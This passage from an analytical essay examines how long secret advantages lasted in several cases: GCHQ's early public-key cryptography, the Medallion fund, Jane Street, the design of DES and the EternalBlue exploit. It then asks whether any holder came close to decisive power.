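British codebreakers made a discovery of similar importance and gained very little from it. Before the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had to share a secret key first, and distributing keys was expensive for the armed forces. James Ellis, who worked for the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could communicate securely without one. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical methods. The dates come mostly from Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*:

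| Discovery | Secret work at GCHQ | Open publication | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages are possible without a shared key | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical method based on factoring, now called RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| The key exchange named after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman | Between January 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 to 34 months |

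GCHQ shared Cocks's method with its allies but did not put it into service. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks agrees with that decision because the method would have needed special hardware and still been very slow, when the aim had been to save money. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, notes that the first military device to use public-key cryptography appeared only in the 1980s, after academics had published the idea. In terms of the earlier formula for total gain, GCHQ had several usable years but a rate of gain close to zero.

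GCHQ misjudged how close its competitors were to public-key cryptography. In June 1976 Diffie and Hellman publicly proposed the general idea without a practical method. In July Ellis wrote in a classified paper that the pair had little idea how to find one. They had one a month later, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*. That October an NSA official concluded that the technique was no longer secret.

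GCHQ kept its early work secret until 1997, two decades after it had lost the advantage. When Diffie asked Ellis in 1982 how he had invented the technique, Ellis denied having done so. The agency kept Cocks's discovery secret for 24 years but was ahead for less than four of them, so counting from discovery to declassification would greatly exaggerate its lead.

### Why these advantages lasted

Advantages that last for years most commonly come from concealed methods. Traders can watch the price move when the Medallion hedge fund buys a share, but they cannot see why it bought. Anyone could read the tables in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), but very few people understood why they were designed that way. By contrast, firms that used microwave links between Chicago and New York had to list their towers in public licences, and kept their advantage for only about two years.

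A secret also lasts longer when few people are looking for it. Suppose each outside team would need an average of 50 years to rediscover a method on its own. With three such teams, the method stays secret for about 17 years on average, but with 30 it lasts only 20 months. There was little public research in cryptography in 1974 and far more by the late 1980s. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler predicted that growing outside expertise would erode his agency's technical advantage, and Bomgardner quotes him as calling this "the surest hardship we must endure".

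Medallion and Jane Street appear to depend more on replacing their methods than on keeping any one of them, much as a state must keep replacing expired exploits. If a firm has 90 profitable signals and loses a third of them each year, only one in 58 still works after ten years, but the firm can stay at 90 by finding 30 new ones a year. If rivals learn to copy faster, so that only a third survive each year, it has to find 60. A rich firm with many researchers can therefore stay ahead for decades even in a field where each advantage is short-lived.

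The holder may also have data or equipment that rivals lack. Better data helped Medallion find patterns that others missed, and Jane Street's capital may have let it make trades that smaller firms could not. Inventors can also lack the equipment they need. GCHQ could not benefit from public-key cryptography until computers became faster, and by then the method was publicly known.

Limited use can also make an advantage last longer, though the holder often gains less from it each year. Because Medallion stays small, its trades move prices less and reveal less about its methods. Jane Street, by contrast, traded so heavily in India that the regulator accused it of moving the market. An agency that uses an exploit against only a few targets also gives defenders fewer chances to notice it.

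Targets' slowness to respond matters most after a secret is out. WannaCry could spread two months after Microsoft released a patch because so many organisations had not installed it. The delay benefited criminals and rival governments, not the NSA, which had developed the exploit that WannaCry used. Investors who traded against the Medallion fund had no equivalent fix, and most could not know that they had sold to it or that the price was too low.

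### How close any holder came to decisive power

Medallion made its owners rich, but it did not make Renaissance as powerful as a state. The Economist estimates that the fund earned about $100 billion in trading profits in its first three decades. Tom Davidson's example of a company with a monopoly on the best AI puts the rest of the world's capital at $400 trillion, about 4,000 times as much. The money brought political influence, but Renaissance's leaders did not use it for a common purpose. Simons was a major donor to the Democrats, while Mercer was one of the most important backers of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

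Trading is also a poor route to domination because the profits depend on other people continuing to trade. A fund that owned most of the world's shares would have hardly anyone left to trade with. A leading fund also cannot use its lead to disable competitors, so they remain free to hire its staff or search for the same patterns.

EternalBlue probably came closest to giving its holder decisive power. Before March 2017 no organisation could have patched the flaw, and former NSA employees believed that an attacker with a foothold in a network could have taken over everything on it. A government using the exploit to destroy as many computers as possible would have done far more damage than WannaCry. But the victims could have rebuilt their systems, and would still have had their armies and factories. The attack would also have revealed the flaw while many of the attacker's own computers still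 had it. To dominate its rivals, the government would have needed a further plan to use the confusion before they recovered.

Codebreaking can influence wars and negotiations, but other countries could still design better ciphers once they knew about differential cryptanalysis. IBM and the NSA delayed them by keeping the design rules of DES secret, but they caught up without stealing anything. This is the only one of these cases in which the holders are known to have withheld an explanation to keep rivals behind.

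### Cases missing from the record

Famous cases are a poor guide to how long a typical advantage lasts, because long-lasting advantages make better stories than short ones. Suppose 1,000 advantages each had a 30 per cent chance of ending in any year. They would last a little over three years on average, but about 28 would survive for ten, and books and articles would mostly describe those 28.

Some investors who look successful also go on to fail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that a lead of months in AI could be decisive, started an investment fund that grew to $45 billion. It then lost 67 per cent in July 2026, News Anyway reports, as semiconductor shares fell and its lenders demanded repayment. The fund relied on judgements about AI companies, not on a secret algorithm. But a list of the most successful investors made that June might well have included him, and would have left out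 the many people who made similar, smaller bets and lost.

Undisclosed cases create the opposite bias. The public learned Medallion's returns only from Zuckerman's book, and outsiders learned how much Jane Street earned from Indian options only after the firm went to court. EternalBlue became known because somebody stole it. Coppersmith explained the secret of DES only after other researchers had rediscovered it. Each holder would have preferred to say nothing, and others may have kept their advantages secret.

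Intelligence agencies also choose which secrets to keep. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until 2014, said the government tells software makers about roughly 90 per cent of the flaws it discovers. Officials presumably keep the flaws they consider most useful, and perhaps least likely to be found by anyone else, so these may last much longer than an average flaw. Outsiders can't check this, because an agency with an old exploit that still works has every reason to keep it secret.
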